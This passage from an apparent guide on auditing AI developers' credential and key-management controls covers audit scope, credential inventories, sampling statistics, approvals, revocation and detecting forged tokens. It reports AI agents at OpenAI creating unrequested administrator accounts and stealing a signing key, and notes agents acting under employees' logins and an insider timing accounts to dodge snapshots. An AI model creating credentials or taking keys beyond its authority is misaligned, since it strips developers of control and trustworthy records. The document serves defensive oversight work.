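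Even an audit with good criteria provides no information about systems it doesn't cover. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic offered customers SOC 2 reports and said they held ISO 27001 certificates, but both described the coverage mainly in terms of products they sell to businesses, such as OpenAI's API and ChatGPT Enterprise. They supply the full SOC 2 reports on request rather than publishing them. A customer may be able to learn from these reports whether a chatbot's servers are secure, but the reports may not help someone worried about theft or sabotage of an unreleased model, because that model may sit in systems that serve no customer.

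Those internal models can be more dangerous than the public ones. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists several kinds, including versions without safeguards that staff use for testing, and "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them. Some internal models may never undergo the evaluations that would show whether they need stronger security. An audit limited to production would skip the credentials for a version of the public model with its refusals removed. The OpenAI incident also began in a research environment.

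An audit can cover research systems without applying the same procedure to every notebook. Researchers constantly create short-lived machines and accounts, and they fairly object that a production-grade approval for each would slow them badly. The audit should cover any research token that can read the weights or alter the monitoring, but it can leave out a token that only starts a small experiment on public data.

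The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines support auditing the wider set of systems. Under them, auditors confirm that a developer's independent assessments cover training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure, and check whether test and research environments use separate keys from production. If a developer insists on a production-only audit, the auditor should at least test whether the keys are separate, since one shared key would let a change made in research reach the production systems.

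### Cloud suppliers

Many developers train and run models on a cloud company's computers. In a SOC 2 report, the developer can include the cloud company's controls, so that the accountants test them as well, or carve them out. A carve-out report covers only the developer's side and lists the controls the developer assumes the cloud company operates. Carving out is often the only practical choice, because a large cloud company won't open its data centres to each customer's auditor. The auditor then relies on the cloud company's own report.

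Gaps between the two reports can leave problems undetected. In its report, the cloud company typically assumes that customers manage their own users and keys, while the developer assumes that the cloud company's key service works and that the cloud company's staff can't misuse it. If a support engineer at the cloud company receives temporary administrator access to the developer's account during an outage and nobody removes it, each company may believe that removal was the other's job, and both reports could be clean. To catch this, the auditor has to compare the two lists of assumptions and confirm that someone performs each task.

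The periods covered by the two reports may not match either. If the cloud company's report ends in March and the developer's in December, the auditor has no independent evidence about the supplier for nine months. Managers often fill this gap with a letter stating that nothing important has changed, which is weaker evidence because nobody has tested it. The supplier's report can also be too narrow in subject matter. Under the Alliance's guidelines, auditors are to review a cloud supplier's SOC 2 report as evidence of physical security, but evidence that a data centre is locked is of little use in establishing who can create a key through a web console.

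Suppliers also include contractors and vendors whose accounts or software can access the developer's systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which access given to an outside contractor allowed an unauthorized group to reach the unreleased Mythos Preview model. An audit that covered only employees' accounts could have found no problems that month. Contractors' credentials belong in scope, as research tokens do, because of what their holders can access.

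### A single date or a period

The last choice is whether to audit controls on a single date or over a period. A Type 1 SOC 2 report describes the controls and whether their design was suitable on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The AICPA's *SOC 2 Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization*, a guide for the accountants who do this work, covers both the design and effectiveness of controls. A Type 1 report provides almost no evidence that credentials changed "only" through a procedure, because the developer can have a well-written procedure and a tidy list of accounts on the chosen day even if someone bypassed the procedure the week before.

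The audit period can also hide problems, especially if it is short. A developer having its first audit might choose a period of three months. If it rotates a signing key every two years, there is only a one in eight chance that a rotation falls within that period. Without one, the auditor has no example to test and may correctly report that there were no exceptions. To assess how the developer rotates that key, the auditor has to look at the last rotation, even though it happened before the period began, and check when the next one is due.

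Gaps between audit periods can also leave changes untested. If one audit period ends in June and the next starts in September, an engineer could create and delete an administrator account in July without either auditor testing the change. Consecutive periods close that gap only if the developer keeps its logs long enough for the auditor to use them. With the 30-day retention that limited the Microsoft investigation, an auditor who arrived at the end of a twelve-month period would have about one month of logs.

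Brundage and colleagues argue that conclusions about AI developers can become outdated within days or weeks. They propose continuous automated checks on fast-changing systems and fresh reviews after serious incidents. For encryption and key management, the Cloud Security Alliance also prefers continuous audits, with a minimum of one a year and one after any security event. Continuous checks work well for questions such as whether a new administrator account has a matching request. They are less suited to determining whether an approver understood the request, so an annual audit is still useful.

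What a report contains can depend on when the audit period ends. A period ending on 30 June 2026 would have included the two administrator accounts that OpenAI's agents created on 26 June, although OpenAI discovered the problem only on 5 July. It would have excluded the theft of the signing key on 13 July. An auditor writing the report in August should ask about events after the period ended and disclose the theft, because a reader deciding in August whether to trust OpenAI's keys would otherwise have information only up to the end of June.

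## Listing every credential and every change

Once the auditor and the developer have agreed on the systems and period the audit will cover, the auditor needs three lists: the safety-relevant credentials at the start of the period, those at the end, and the changes in between. The auditor picks which changes to examine from the third list, so a change missing from it cannot be picked.

The developer usually produces these lists, which is a problem because it is also the party under audit. Financial auditors face the same problem with a company's own list of invoices. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, an evidence standard from the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, tells auditors to test either the accuracy and completeness of information from the company or the company's controls over it. They also have to judge whether the information is detailed enough. GAO's *Federal Information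 System Controls Audit Manual*, a handbook from the US Congress's audit office, tells auditors to assess such information before using it to test any controls. The June 2026 edition keeps this instruction. Neither document binds someone auditing an AI developer's credentials, but the same reasoning applies.

### Where to look for credentials

It is safer to start from what the credentials give access to than from a secrets vault, which holds only the secrets that somebody put there. For one model's stored weights, the auditor lists every person, program and AI agent with permission to read or overwrite them, including those who have it through a group. The auditor then lists the credentials that each of them holds, and adds anyone who can grant the permission to others.

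The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines describe part of this process. For each model in a sample, the auditor collects the names of all the staff and automated systems that can modify it, including training pipelines and deployment software. A sample can't establish that credentials changed "only" through the procedure, so the auditor should cover every model in scope, which requires a reliable list of models. The Alliance suggests checking the developer's list against the logs of training jobs, which could reveal an unregistered, half-trained copy of a model.

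The table lists the main places to search. A build system turns code into runnable software, a cluster is a group of machines that share training jobs, and a package registry is an internal store of software, like the one OpenAI's agents took over.

| Place | What to list | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Users, administrators and connected applications | Payroll and contractor records |
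| Cloud accounts | Roles, access keys and the accounts themselves | The cloud company's bills |
| Secrets vault | Names and versions of secrets, and the rules for releasing them | Logins to the systems that the secrets open |
| HSM | Keys, and who may use each one | The keys that other systems trust |
| Build system | Tokens that can publish software or deploy a model | Deployment logs |
| Cluster | Service accounts and certificates | Logs of training jobs |
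| Package registry | Administrators, upload tokens and the signing key | The registry's login records |
| Outside services | API keys and support accounts | The supplier's own list |

Credentials outside the vault are harder to find. Engineers paste keys into code, research notebooks and settings files, usually because it is the quickest way to get something working. The Alliance's guidelines have auditors check that no keys are embedded in code repositories or in the packaged software that runs a model, and that credentials don't leak into logs or crash reports. An auditor can search each of these places. Scanning software will find keys that have a recognisable format, including those in old versions of the code, but it will often miss a password that somebody made up. The developer's staff can run the scan while the auditor watches, with the output limited to each key's location and identifier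 so that the auditor never handles the secrets.

Login records reveal some of the credentials that a scan misses. Every successful login uses a credential, so the auditor can group six months of logins by credential identifier and look for identifiers that aren't on the list. This will reveal, for example, a forgotten backup script that logs in every night with its own key. A spare administrator key that nobody has used won't appear in the login records, so to find it the auditor needs the full list of keys from the system that would accept it.

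### Testing whether a list is complete

A developer's spreadsheet of credentials is usually the output of a query, and small choices in the query can leave out many records. GAO tells auditors to verify the "extraction parameters", the settings that determine which records come out. The auditor should therefore watch someone run the query and read each of its filters. A filter for active accounts drops the disabled ones, which an administrator may be able to re-enable in seconds. A filter for users may drop every service account. If the query uses Californian dates and the logs use UTC, the list will be wrong by several hours at each end of the period.

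The auditor should also ask whose account ran the query. Many systems return only the records that the account has permission to see, without warning that the list is incomplete. An engineer with no access to a research project can run a correct query in front of the auditor and get a list that omits that project's credentials.

Counting rows catches a more mundane failure, an export that was cut short. If the identity provider's console shows 1,240 service accounts and the spreadsheet has 1,000 rows, the export probably stopped at a 1,000-row limit and nobody noticed because the file looked complete. The auditor compares the counts in the system, the export and the file they receive, since somebody may have edited the file before sending it.

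The auditor can also test the query by planting a credential. Before the query runs, the auditor asks the developer to create a harmless test token through the normal procedure, without telling the person who will run the query. If the token is missing from the result, other credentials are missing too, most likely those of the same type or from the same project. Finding the token is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the query picks up tokens like that one, so it is worth planting several of different kinds in different systems.

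All these tests check that a list matches the system it came from. They don't show that the developer included every system. To check that, the auditor needs a source that the developer's staff don't control. The PCAOB ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence that comes only from inside the company, and evidence that auditors obtain directly above evidence they obtain indirectly. A cloud company's bill, for example, may not list individual keys, but it should show a charge for every account that did substantial work. If a research team opened its own cloud account on a company card and trained a model there, the charge will appear somewhere, even if no inventory lists the account.

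If the developer forwards the bill as a spreadsheet, the auditor is relying on outside evidence that the developer could have changed. The PCAOB asks auditors to find out how a company received and stored such a file, and to test either whether anyone modified it or the controls over it. This rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025), so auditors are still getting used to it. An auditor can avoid most of this problem by getting the bill from the cloud company or by watching someone download it.

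Two lists can also look independent when they aren't. Radical Compliance's *PCAOB Alert on Company-Produced Evidence* reduces a PCAOB bulletin to the idea that auditors must understand where a company's data comes from. If a developer's weekly access report and its dashboard draw on the same database, both will omit any key missing from it, and the two will still agree. The auditor has to trace each list to its source before treating their agreement as evidence.

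An empty list needs the same care. If a developer reports no emergency changes in six months, there may have been none, or staff may have made some without recording them. GAO tells auditors to corroborate a claim that there was no occasion to use a control. To do this, auditors can follow the Alliance's guidelines, which compare the list of exceptions with monitoring alerts, incident logs and post-incident reviews. For example, if service came back within an hour of a 3 a.m. outage in March, the auditor should ask which account the engineer used to restore it.

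### Comparing the opening and closing lists

With a list for each end of the period, the auditor can check whether the recorded changes explain the difference between them. Take an invented developer that opens a six-month period with 1,840 safety-relevant credentials. During the period it records 310 creations, 265 revocations and 1,425 rotations, or 2,000 changes in all. A rotation replaces the secret but leaves the credential on the list, so only creations and revocations affect the total:

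1,840 + 310 − 265 = 1,885

The closing list has 1,892 credentials, seven more than it should. If the opening list was complete and every recorded revocation took effect, nobody recorded the creation of at least seven of these credentials.

There could be more than seven, because an unrecorded creation and an unrecorded deletion cancel out in the total. An intruder who made seven administrator accounts could have deleted seven neglected ones, and the total would have come to exactly 1,885. So the auditor has to compare the lists item by item. To do this, the auditor takes the 1,840 opening entries, adds the 310 recorded creations, strikes out the 265 recorded revocations, and matches the result against the closing list. Suppose it comes out like this:

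| Result of the comparison | Credentials |
|---|---|
| On the expected list and the closing list | 1,881 |
| On the closing list, with no recorded creation | 9 |
| On the closing list, despite a recorded revocation | 2 |
| On the expected list but missing from the closing list | 4 |

The difference of seven comes from 15 discrepancies. Nine credentials appeared without a record, four disappeared without one, and two are old credentials that the developer believes it has revoked. Those two may be the most urgent, since probably nobody is watching them.

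The auditor should match credentials across the two lists by permanent identifier and creation date, which most systems give each credential. Matching by name isn't enough, because someone could delete a token called "deploy-prod" and create another with the same name and wider permissions, and the two lists would still agree.

The auditor and the developer also need to agree on what counts as one credential. In some systems, a rotation produces a new key with a new identifier, and both keys work until someone withdraws the old one, as with OpenAI's macOS certificates. If each key counted as a separate credential, seven rotations in progress on the closing date would innocently explain the whole difference of seven. In this example, the old and new keys count as two versions of one credential, so rotations in progress can't explain it.

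A change in permissions can also add a credential to the list. If someone gives an old reporting token the right to edit the monitoring system, the token becomes safety-relevant. It therefore helps to include all credentials in both snapshots and pick out the safety-relevant ones afterwards, so that the auditor can tell a new token from an old one with new permissions.

Comparing the names and identifiers on the opening and closing lists would not reveal a secret that someone replaced without recording it, because the credential keeps both. The auditor can find such replacements from version numbers, which many systems increase by one each time someone stores a new secret. If a deployment token was at version 4 on the opening list and version 7 on the closing list, there should be three recorded rotations. If there are only two, someone replaced the secret once without recording it and may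 have kept a copy of the new one.

The auditor again has to check each credential separately, because one unrecorded rotation and one recorded rotation that never happened would leave the total at 1,425. The same check exposes missed rotations, because a key that was due for replacement in April and still has its January version number can't have been replaced. For systems that don't number versions, the auditor can compare key fingerprints, short values that identify a key without revealing it. Credentials that the developer revoked during the period aren't on the closing list, so the auditor has to get their last version numbers from the logs.

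The auditor does not need to sample at this stage. GAO points out that auditors can use automated tools to test every item in a population. A laptop can compare two lists of this size in seconds. Most of the work is getting lists with usable identifiers and then explaining the differences.

The PCAOB requires auditors to resolve any inconsistency between two sources and consider how it affects the rest of the audit. The developer will often have an explanation, such as an engineer who forgot to file a ticket, and may offer a corrected list. The auditor should keep the original too, because its errors are evidence of how well the developer tracks its credentials. One unrecorded administrator account is enough to disprove the developer's claim that credentials changed only through its procedure. Nine unrecorded creations among 1,892 credentials therefore matter, even though an error rate below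 half of one percent might be acceptable for invoices.

### Short-lived tokens

This comparison doesn't work for tokens that last an hour. If 2,000 jobs each receive a new token every hour, the issuing system will create about 8.7 million tokens in six months. Almost none will exist on both the opening and closing dates, and a full list would be of little use. The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines also recommend short-term tokens for critical model operations, so a well-run developer may have the fewest credentials to list for those operations.

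The auditor lists the issuers instead. Each entry should include the issuer's signing key, the rules on who can get a token and what the token permits, the longest lifetime a token can have, and the people who can edit those rules. The list of changes then includes every edit to the rules. If an administrator raises the maximum lifetime from an hour to a year, that one edit lets any job obtain what is in effect a permanent key.

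Developers and auditors need to agree on how long a token can last and still count as temporary, because people use the word loosely. A limit of 24 hours would be reasonable, and any token that can last longer would go on the ordinary list. Jobs also have to authenticate before an issuer will give them a token. If they do so with a long-lived secret, that secret belongs on the ordinary list too.

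To find all the issuers, the auditor looks at the systems that accept the tokens. Each system has a setting that lists the issuers or signing keys it trusts. An intruder who can edit that setting can add his own key instead of stealing one, and the system will accept whatever he signs with it. The auditor therefore collects the trusted keys from every system in scope and looks for any that don't belong to a known issuer.

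If someone steals a genuine signing key, as OpenAI's agents did, listing issuers won't reveal it. The auditor still has to compare the tokens in use with the tokens issued.

### What the comparison can miss

Comparing the opening and closing lists will not expose a rogue credential that is on both. Suppose an audit of OpenAI's package store had covered a period starting on 1 July 2026. The two administrator accounts that the agents created on 26 June would have been on the opening list, so the auditor would not have expected a record of their creation during the period. In a first audit, someone therefore has to justify the opening list itself. Tracing all 1,840 credentials in the example to an original approval may be impossible, because some will be older than the current ticketing system. A fair substitute is to have a named owner confirm in writing what each credential is for, and to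 look for approvals for at least the administrator accounts and signing keys. Later audits can start from the previous closing list, provided that there is no gap between the periods.

The most serious weakness is that a credential created after one snapshot and deleted before the next appears on neither list, so comparing the lists' totals or individual entries will not reveal it.

Extra snapshots at unpredictable times help with this. If the auditor takes twelve at random moments over six months, the chance that at least one of them catches a given credential depends on how long it existed:

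| How long the credential existed | Chance of appearing in at least one of 12 snapshots |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 88% |
| 9 days | 46% |
| 3 days | 18% |
| 1 hour | 0.3% |

The accounts in OpenAI's package store lasted about nine days, so a dozen surprise snapshots would have had roughly an even chance of including them. Daily snapshots would certainly have included them, and they take little work once the query is written. But an insider who knows the hour of the daily snapshot can easily evade it by deleting his account beforehand and creating it again afterwards. Combining daily snapshots with a few at random times is probably best.

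An auditor will find it hard to surprise a developer whose own staff have to run the query. The PCAOB warns that watching a process gives evidence only about that moment, and that people may behave differently when watched. An email asking for a snapshot at two o'clock gives an administrator time to remove something. It works better if the auditor can start the query without asking anyone, or if a program starts it at random times that nobody at the company can see in advance.

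Snapshots rarely catch a credential that existed for only an hour. Some systems keep deleted accounts in a recycle bin for a few weeks, and others number accounts in sequence, so a missing number suggests a deletion. An auditor should check for both, although an administrator may be able to empty the bin, and a missing number doesn't show what the account was for. Otherwise, the only evidence of a short-lived credential is in the logs of the systems that created or accepted it. The auditor should extract every creation and deletion from those logs and add any that the developer left off its list of changes. The reliability of the resulting list depends on proof that nobody has altered the logs.

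## Testing whether each change was authorised

A complete list of credential changes doesn't show that anyone approved them. For the invented developer with 2,000 recorded changes in six months, the list would look the same whether the developer considered each change carefully or a manager approved them all without reading them. So the auditor has to test the approvals, and also check that engineers did what the approvals allowed and that the old secrets stopped working.

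Published procedures cover much of this work. NIST (2022) wrote SP 800-53A, a guide to assessing the controls in its catalogue, and NIST (2025) updated it. According to *800-53a*, a set of online notes on the guide, an assessor can examine, interview and test, applying these methods to documents, technical safeguards, activities and people. To assess a token rotation, an auditor would read the procedure, check the vault's settings, watch a rotation and question the engineer. GAO's *FISCAM* (2026), the US federal audit manual, adds that answers to questions are not sufficient evidence on their own, so the auditor would still need to check an engineer's claim that "we always get approval".

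### Walking through one change

The auditor starts with one finished change, such as the rotation of a deployment token, and follows it from the request to the withdrawal of the old token with the people who did the work. The engineer shows her request, and the manager shows where she approved it and what information was on her screen at the time. The auditor finds the new token in the deployment system's log, then looks for evidence that the old one was withdrawn. By the end, the auditor should know which system holds each record and who can edit it.

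The auditor can also test the controls by asking staff to try to break the rules while she watches. An engineer tries to approve her own request for a harmless test token, and an administrator tries to create one with no request at all. If the system refuses both, it enforces approval, and the auditor can concentrate on the approval settings and whether anyone changed them during the audit period. If the administrator succeeds, any administrator can skip approval, so the auditor has to look for an approval behind every change.

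GAO distinguishes between flaws in a control's design, implementation and operation. A procedure that lets engineers approve their own requests has a design flaw. If the procedure requires a second person but nobody switched on the setting that enforces this, the control has an implementation flaw. If administrators switch the setting off whenever they are busy, it has an operating flaw. Auditors test the design first, because there is little point in checking 2,000 approvals if the procedure couldn't have stopped an unauthorised change.

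GAO also lets auditors skip tests of controls that depend on another control that has already failed. If any engineer can log in as any manager, for example, the quality of the approvals hardly matters. The auditor should still match changes with approvals, though, because one change with no approval disproves the developer's claim that every change was authorised.

Auditors should review the manual's sample controls before using them. One calls for periodic password changes, for example every 30 to 90 days. This conflicts with NIST's current advice, so an auditor who copied the control would mark a developer down for following NIST.

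### Matching in both directions

An auditor can start from a change in a system's log and look for its approval, or start from an approval and look for the change.

An auditor who starts from the log of the system that issued the credentials can find changes that nobody approved, such as a token an administrator created and forgot. A search of the tickets would miss these. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard on audit sampling, describes the same problem in financial audits. Asking customers to confirm the debts in a company's books won't reveal debts that the company left out. To find omissions, the auditor has to select from a source that includes the omitted items, such as shipping documents for unrecorded sales.

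By checking approvals against the log, an auditor can find changes that never happened or that went further than the approval allowed. If a manager approved a revocation in March and the log has no matching entry, the old key may still work or, more worryingly, someone may have deleted the entry. If the manager approved a token that could only read the monitoring system and the log shows one that can also edit it, the engineer exceeded the approval.

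The program that matches changes to tickets should compare the credential's permanent identifier, the action and the permissions, and use each approval only once unless it covers several changes. If the program matches only by team and date, an engineer with approval for one token can create two on the same day and both will match. A rotation should have two log entries, one for creating the new secret and one for withdrawing the old one, so a ticket with only one of them belongs to an unfinished rotation. Under the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines, auditors review tickets, patch logs and change approvals for a sample of software fixes, and the equivalent records for credentials work just as well.

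### Genuine and empty approvals

A matched approval may still be worthless. A program can run four basic tests on every one of the 2,000 changes, but each test has a gap that a simple version would miss:

| Test | What to compare | What a simple check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else approved the change | The people behind the two accounts | One engineer with both an ordinary and an administrator account |
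| The approval came first | The two systems' own timestamps | A request that someone widened after the approval |
| The approver had authority | The list of approvers on that day | Someone who joined the list for an hour |
| The ticket covers this credential | Identifier, action and permissions | A standing ticket to "rotate keys as needed" |

To test whether two different people acted, the auditor needs a list that links accounts to employees, preferably from the personnel department. To test whether the approver had authority, the auditor needs the list of approvers as it stood when the change was approved. A manager who has the role now may not have had it then, and one who has since left may have been entitled to approve the change. The auditor also needs a record of edits to the list, because an administrator who can add himself to it can approve anything while he is on it.

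NIST's method for automating this sort of work divides each control into small parts, called determination statements, and assesses them one at a time. This is better than having a program check whether a change was "properly approved", because the auditor can see which part failed.

No program can tell whether the manager thought about a request, but the time she took gives a hint. A manager who approved 40 new administrator accounts in four minutes can't have read much, though four seconds may be enough for a routine rotation she has seen every week for a year. If she has never refused a request, she may not be checking them, or engineers may have learned what to ask for. It helps to pick ten approvals and ask her what each token was for and what she checked. GAO suggests asking whether account administrators raise questionable authorizations with the systems' owners. If they do, the developer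 should have emails that show it.

A planted request is a stronger test. With a senior executive's agreement, someone requests a token to read usage statistics but includes permission to edit the safety filters. If the manager approves the request, the auditor cancels it before anyone creates the token. One approval could be a lapse, so the auditor should test several managers before concluding that managers at this developer approve requests without checking them.

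In some systems, approvers digitally sign each approval with their own key. A valid signature shows only that someone or something used that key, so GAO's manual overstates what such signatures prove when it describes them as "irrefutable evidence" that a user, or a process acting for the user, performed an action.

### Emergencies, scripts and AI agents

GAO has auditors check that an organisation specifies who may use emergency accounts, when, and for which tasks. The auditor then compares each use with the incident that justified it. Suppose an engineer used an emergency account from 02:10 to 02:50 to restore a failed model server. According to the log, she created two keys, one for the server and one for the monitoring system, which hadn't failed. The incident didn't justify the second key, but a reviewer who read only the incident summary would have accepted it.

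So someone other than the engineer should do the later review, and it should list every credential that the engineer created. The auditor also checks that someone revoked the temporary keys. GAO recommends changing a shared password promptly when the group's membership changes. By the same reasoning, a developer should change the emergency account's password after each use, since one more person now knows it. There are usually few emergencies, so the auditor can examine them all.

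When rotation is automated, the approval covers the schedule and the script. The auditor tests that approval, every later edit to the script, and the permissions of the account that runs it. GAO allows auditors to observe only one or a few instances of some automated controls, but says their conclusion depends partly on the controls around the software. If an engineer can edit the script without review, seeing it work in January is weak evidence that it worked in June.

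The auditor should also count the runs. A nightly job should run 181 times between January and June 2026. If the log shows 170 successful runs, the token kept its old secret on 11 nights, and someone should have received an alert each time. Listing everything else the script's account did is equally important.

AI agents are harder to audit when they work under an employee's identity. An engineer might ask a coding agent to fix a failed deployment under her login. If the agent creates a token, the log shows her name whether or not she wanted one. OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts that nobody had asked for. Separation of duties can fail in the same way. If the engineer's agent files a request and the manager's agent approves it, the record contains both people's names even if neither has read the request.

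The auditor should ask which AI agents can use employees' logins, then check whether the logs distinguish an agent's session from a person's. If they don't, the auditor can't tell from the logs who made a change, which is a design flaw even if every change so far was harmless. It is better to give each agent its own identity, make a named employee responsible for it, and require a physical act, such as touching a security key, to approve a change.

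The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines have auditors evaluate a model's refusals and output filters as the first line of defence in keeping agents within their limits. For credentials, it is better to test permissions, because a model that refuses a request today may comply with a reworded one tomorrow. The developer can instruct an agent to create an administrator token in an isolated test account with the same rules as the real one. If the agent tries and the vault blocks the request, the limit doesn't depend on the model refusing. If the agent declines, the auditor has learned nothing about the vault and needs to send the same request directly with the agent's credentials.

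### How much a sample can show

Auditors usually test a sample of changes rather than all of them. If a fraction p of the changes are bad, one picked at random is good with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all good with probability of about (1 − p)^n. A clean sample of n changes therefore gives this much confidence that the deviation rate is below p:

confidence = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If an auditor checks a sample of 59 changes and finds that all were authorised, they can be just over 95% confident (1 − 0.95^59) that the rate of unauthorised changes is below 5%. No smaller sample gives 95% confidence. The PCAOB gives almost the same example, in which an auditor can tolerate a 5% deviation rate and finds no deviations in a sample of 60. The risk that the true rate is higher may then be acceptably low. As a rule of thumb, a sample of n changes with no deviations gives 95% confidence that the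 rate is below 3/n, so showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 changes.

The 95% means that if 5% or more of the changes were bad, a sample of 59 would have included at least one of them at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that fewer than 5% of the changes were bad.

Among 2,000 credential changes, a limit of 5% leaves room for almost 100 bad ones, any of which might be an intruder's administrator account. The table shows how often a random sample from the 2,000 would include at least one bad change:

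| Changes tested | If 5 are bad | If 20 are bad | If 100 are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6% | 22% | 72% |
| 60 | 14% | 46% | 96% |
| 300 | 56% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 900 | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If five of 2,000 changes were unauthorised, an auditor who tested 60 at random would miss all five about 86% of the time and could truthfully report no exceptions. If only one were unauthorised, the auditor would need to test 1,900 changes for a 95% chance of finding it.

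Finding one deviation in a sample of 60 lowers confidence that the true rate is below 5% from 95% to about 81%, because a true rate of 5% would produce one deviation or none about 19% of the time. The PCAOB suggests that two or more deviations in 60 may make the risk unacceptably high, but even one is too many to support a claim that only authorised changes were made.

The PCAOB justifies sampling by weighing the cost of examining all the data against the harm from a wrong conclusion. If these don't justify accepting some uncertainty, it says, the only alternative is to examine everything. For credentials, a program can match changes to authorisations with little effort, and the harm from one missed key could be very large. An auditor who has to conclude whether only authorised changes were made should therefore use a program to check every change.

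Sampling is still useful where a person has to make the judgement. An auditor can interview managers about 60 approvals but not 2,000, and an estimated rate is a reasonable answer to a question such as "do managers usually read the requests?" The auditor should examine every change to signing keys and administrator accounts individually instead of sampling them.

In its table for small populations, GAO suggests testing two to four instances of a control that operates monthly. If one of twelve monthly rotations of a signing key went wrong, a random sample of four would include it only a third of the time. Reading all twelve records might take an afternoon, so GAO's suggestion is too lenient here. GAO says auditors may decide to test every instance of a control that operates only once or twice a year.

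The auditor, not the developer, should draw the sample from the whole audit period. If the research and production teams approve changes in different ways, each needs its own sample, since 60 properly approved changes in production are no evidence about approvals in research. Under PCAOB standards, auditors ordinarily treat an item they can't test as a deviation, so a developer that has lost three of 60 sampled tickets starts with three deviations.

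The PCAOB warns that an auditor can apply a procedure to every item and still miss a problem, either because the procedure was wrong for the purpose or because the auditor didn't recognise what was in the documents. For example, a program that checks only for an approver's name will pass 2,000 changes that were approved without any real review.

### Whether the old secret still works

The simplest way to test a revocation is to try the old secret. GAO has auditors watch staff attempt to log in with invalid credentials, and the same procedure works here. The engineer first makes a harmless request with the new secret, such as asking the system which account she is using. She then makes the same request from the same machine with the old secret. Without the first step, a refusal of the old secret might be due to a network fault or a typing mistake.

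The auditor should read the error message. "Key revoked" is good evidence that the key no longer works, but "permission denied" may mean that the key still works and lacks permission for that request.

The engineer has to run this test on the live systems, because a test copy may have different settings. Gomez and colleagues see this kind of realism as the main advantage of auditing the systems around a model. The engineer should also try the old secret on every system that used to accept it. Some systems check a token with its issuer each time someone presents it, while others check only its signature and expiry date and will accept a revoked token until it expires. If the procedure allows a 15-minute delay, the engineer tries again when that time is up. To test whether open sessions survive, she logs in with the old secret before the rotation, leaves the session open, and tries to use it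 afterwards.

Often nobody can try the old secret because the developer has properly destroyed it. The auditor can instead have someone create a test token, keep a copy and send the token through the ordinary revocation process without telling the engineer who handles it that it is a test. If the copy then fails, the process works for tokens of that type. This doesn't show that any particular earlier revocation worked, so for past changes the auditor relies on the logs and on the key's status in the system that accepts it. In the example, the developer withdrew 1,690 secrets (1,425 by rotation and 265 by revocation). A program can check whether anyone logged in successfully with any of them after its withdrawal. A successful login proves that the secret still worked, but a secret that nobody tried may have still worked too.

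To retire a signing key, the developer has to stop signing with it and every system has to stop trusting it. Microsoft's 2016 key was dangerous because systems still trusted it. If the old key is still in an HSM, the developer can sign a harmless test token with it and present the token to each system. If the key no longer exists, the auditor has to check each system's list of trusted keys.

Revocation also covers people who leave or change jobs. Under an account-management checklist in an AT&T contract document (2018), the assessor collects lists of active accounts, recent leavers and recently disabled accounts, along with each user's last login date. Comparing the first two lists shows whether a leaver's account is still active, and the login date shows whether anyone has used it since they left. GAO also asks why nobody has removed the disabled accounts.

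But a list of leavers can be too narrow. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags New IRS Security Gaps, 21 Fixes Still Outstanding* reports that GAO found the US tax agency had been slow to revoke access for employees on administrative leave. They might not have appeared on a list of leavers because they were still employees. At an AI developer, the auditor should also ask for records of transfers and ended contracts, because a researcher who moves from the safety team to marketing no longer needs a key to the monitoring system.

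### Tokens that nobody issued

To find tokens forged with a stolen signing key, the auditor compares the tokens the issuer created with the tokens other systems accepted. Any accepted token that the issuer has no record of needs an explanation. The comparison works only if both the issuer and the accepting systems record each token's unique identifier.

The list of issued tokens has to begin earlier than the list of accepted ones, by at least the longest lifetime a token can have, because a token used at 00:10 on the first day of the period may have been issued at 23:40 the night before. The auditor also has to include tokens from every legitimate issuer, or thousands of ordinary tokens will look forged.

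Even then, the test will produce false alarms. If an issuer creates 8.7 million tokens in six months, as in the example of the hourly jobs, losing one log entry in 10,000 will leave about 870 genuine tokens without a record. Tokens whose records were lost through a fault will probably be scattered across ordinary jobs or bunched around an outage. Forged tokens are more likely to carry administrator rights, come from an unfamiliar machine or last longer than the issuer allows. The auditor should follow up the administrator tokens first. A developer that wants this test to work should also fix the log losses, because forged tokens could be mistaken for genuine ones with missing records.

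A careful forger can copy a genuine token's identifier, so the program should also compare the rest of the token, including the user, permissions, time of issue and expiry. If the issuer gave token 4471 to a backup job with permission to read one folder, and a system accepted token 4471 with administrator rights, somebody forged a second token. An exact copy would pass this comparison, but it would give a thief no more access than the original would.

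If the issuer keeps no identifiers, the auditor can look for tokens dated to a time when the issuer was offline, or tokens with a combination of permissions that it never grants. These checks catch only careless forgers. For keys in an HSM, the auditor can compare the number of signatures the device made with the number of tokens the issuer recorded. Extra signatures suggest that someone with permission to use the device signed something outside the normal process. The comparison cannot detect tokens that a thief signs on another computer with a copied key, because the HSM does not make those signatures.

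The auditor should tell the developer about any unexplained administrator token at once, rather than waiting for the report, so that the developer can retire the signing key before a thief uses it to make more tokens.

### Mistakes, weak controls and concealment

GAO distinguishes deviations from deficiencies. A deviation occurs when a control differs from what the auditor expected. A deficiency exists when a control doesn't allow staff to prevent errors or to catch and correct them in time. A single deviation may or may not indicate a deficiency, and the auditor has to find out what caused it.

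Suppose the matching turns up an administrator token with no approval. The engineer who created it says she did so during an outage on a Friday night and forgot to file the ticket. The auditor checks her explanation against records she doesn't control, such as the outage alert, and looks at what she or anyone else did with the token while it was valid. If she used it only to restart the failed service and revoked it an hour later, the missing approval was probably a mistake. The auditor should still look at her other changes and at what happened during other outages.

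If four engineers did the same thing in six different outages, the cause is probably not forgetfulness but something they shared, perhaps having no way to reach an approver when on call at night. The auditor then extends the testing to every out-of-hours change, including those with tickets, since staff may have filed some tickets afterwards. The auditor also looks for a compensating control, meaning another safeguard against the same risk. An alert to the security team whenever someone creates an administrator token might be one, but the auditor needs evidence that the alerts arrived on those six nights and that someone read them. If the safeguard worked, GAO allows the auditor to conclude that the control's objective was met, but the auditor must still report the deviations to management.

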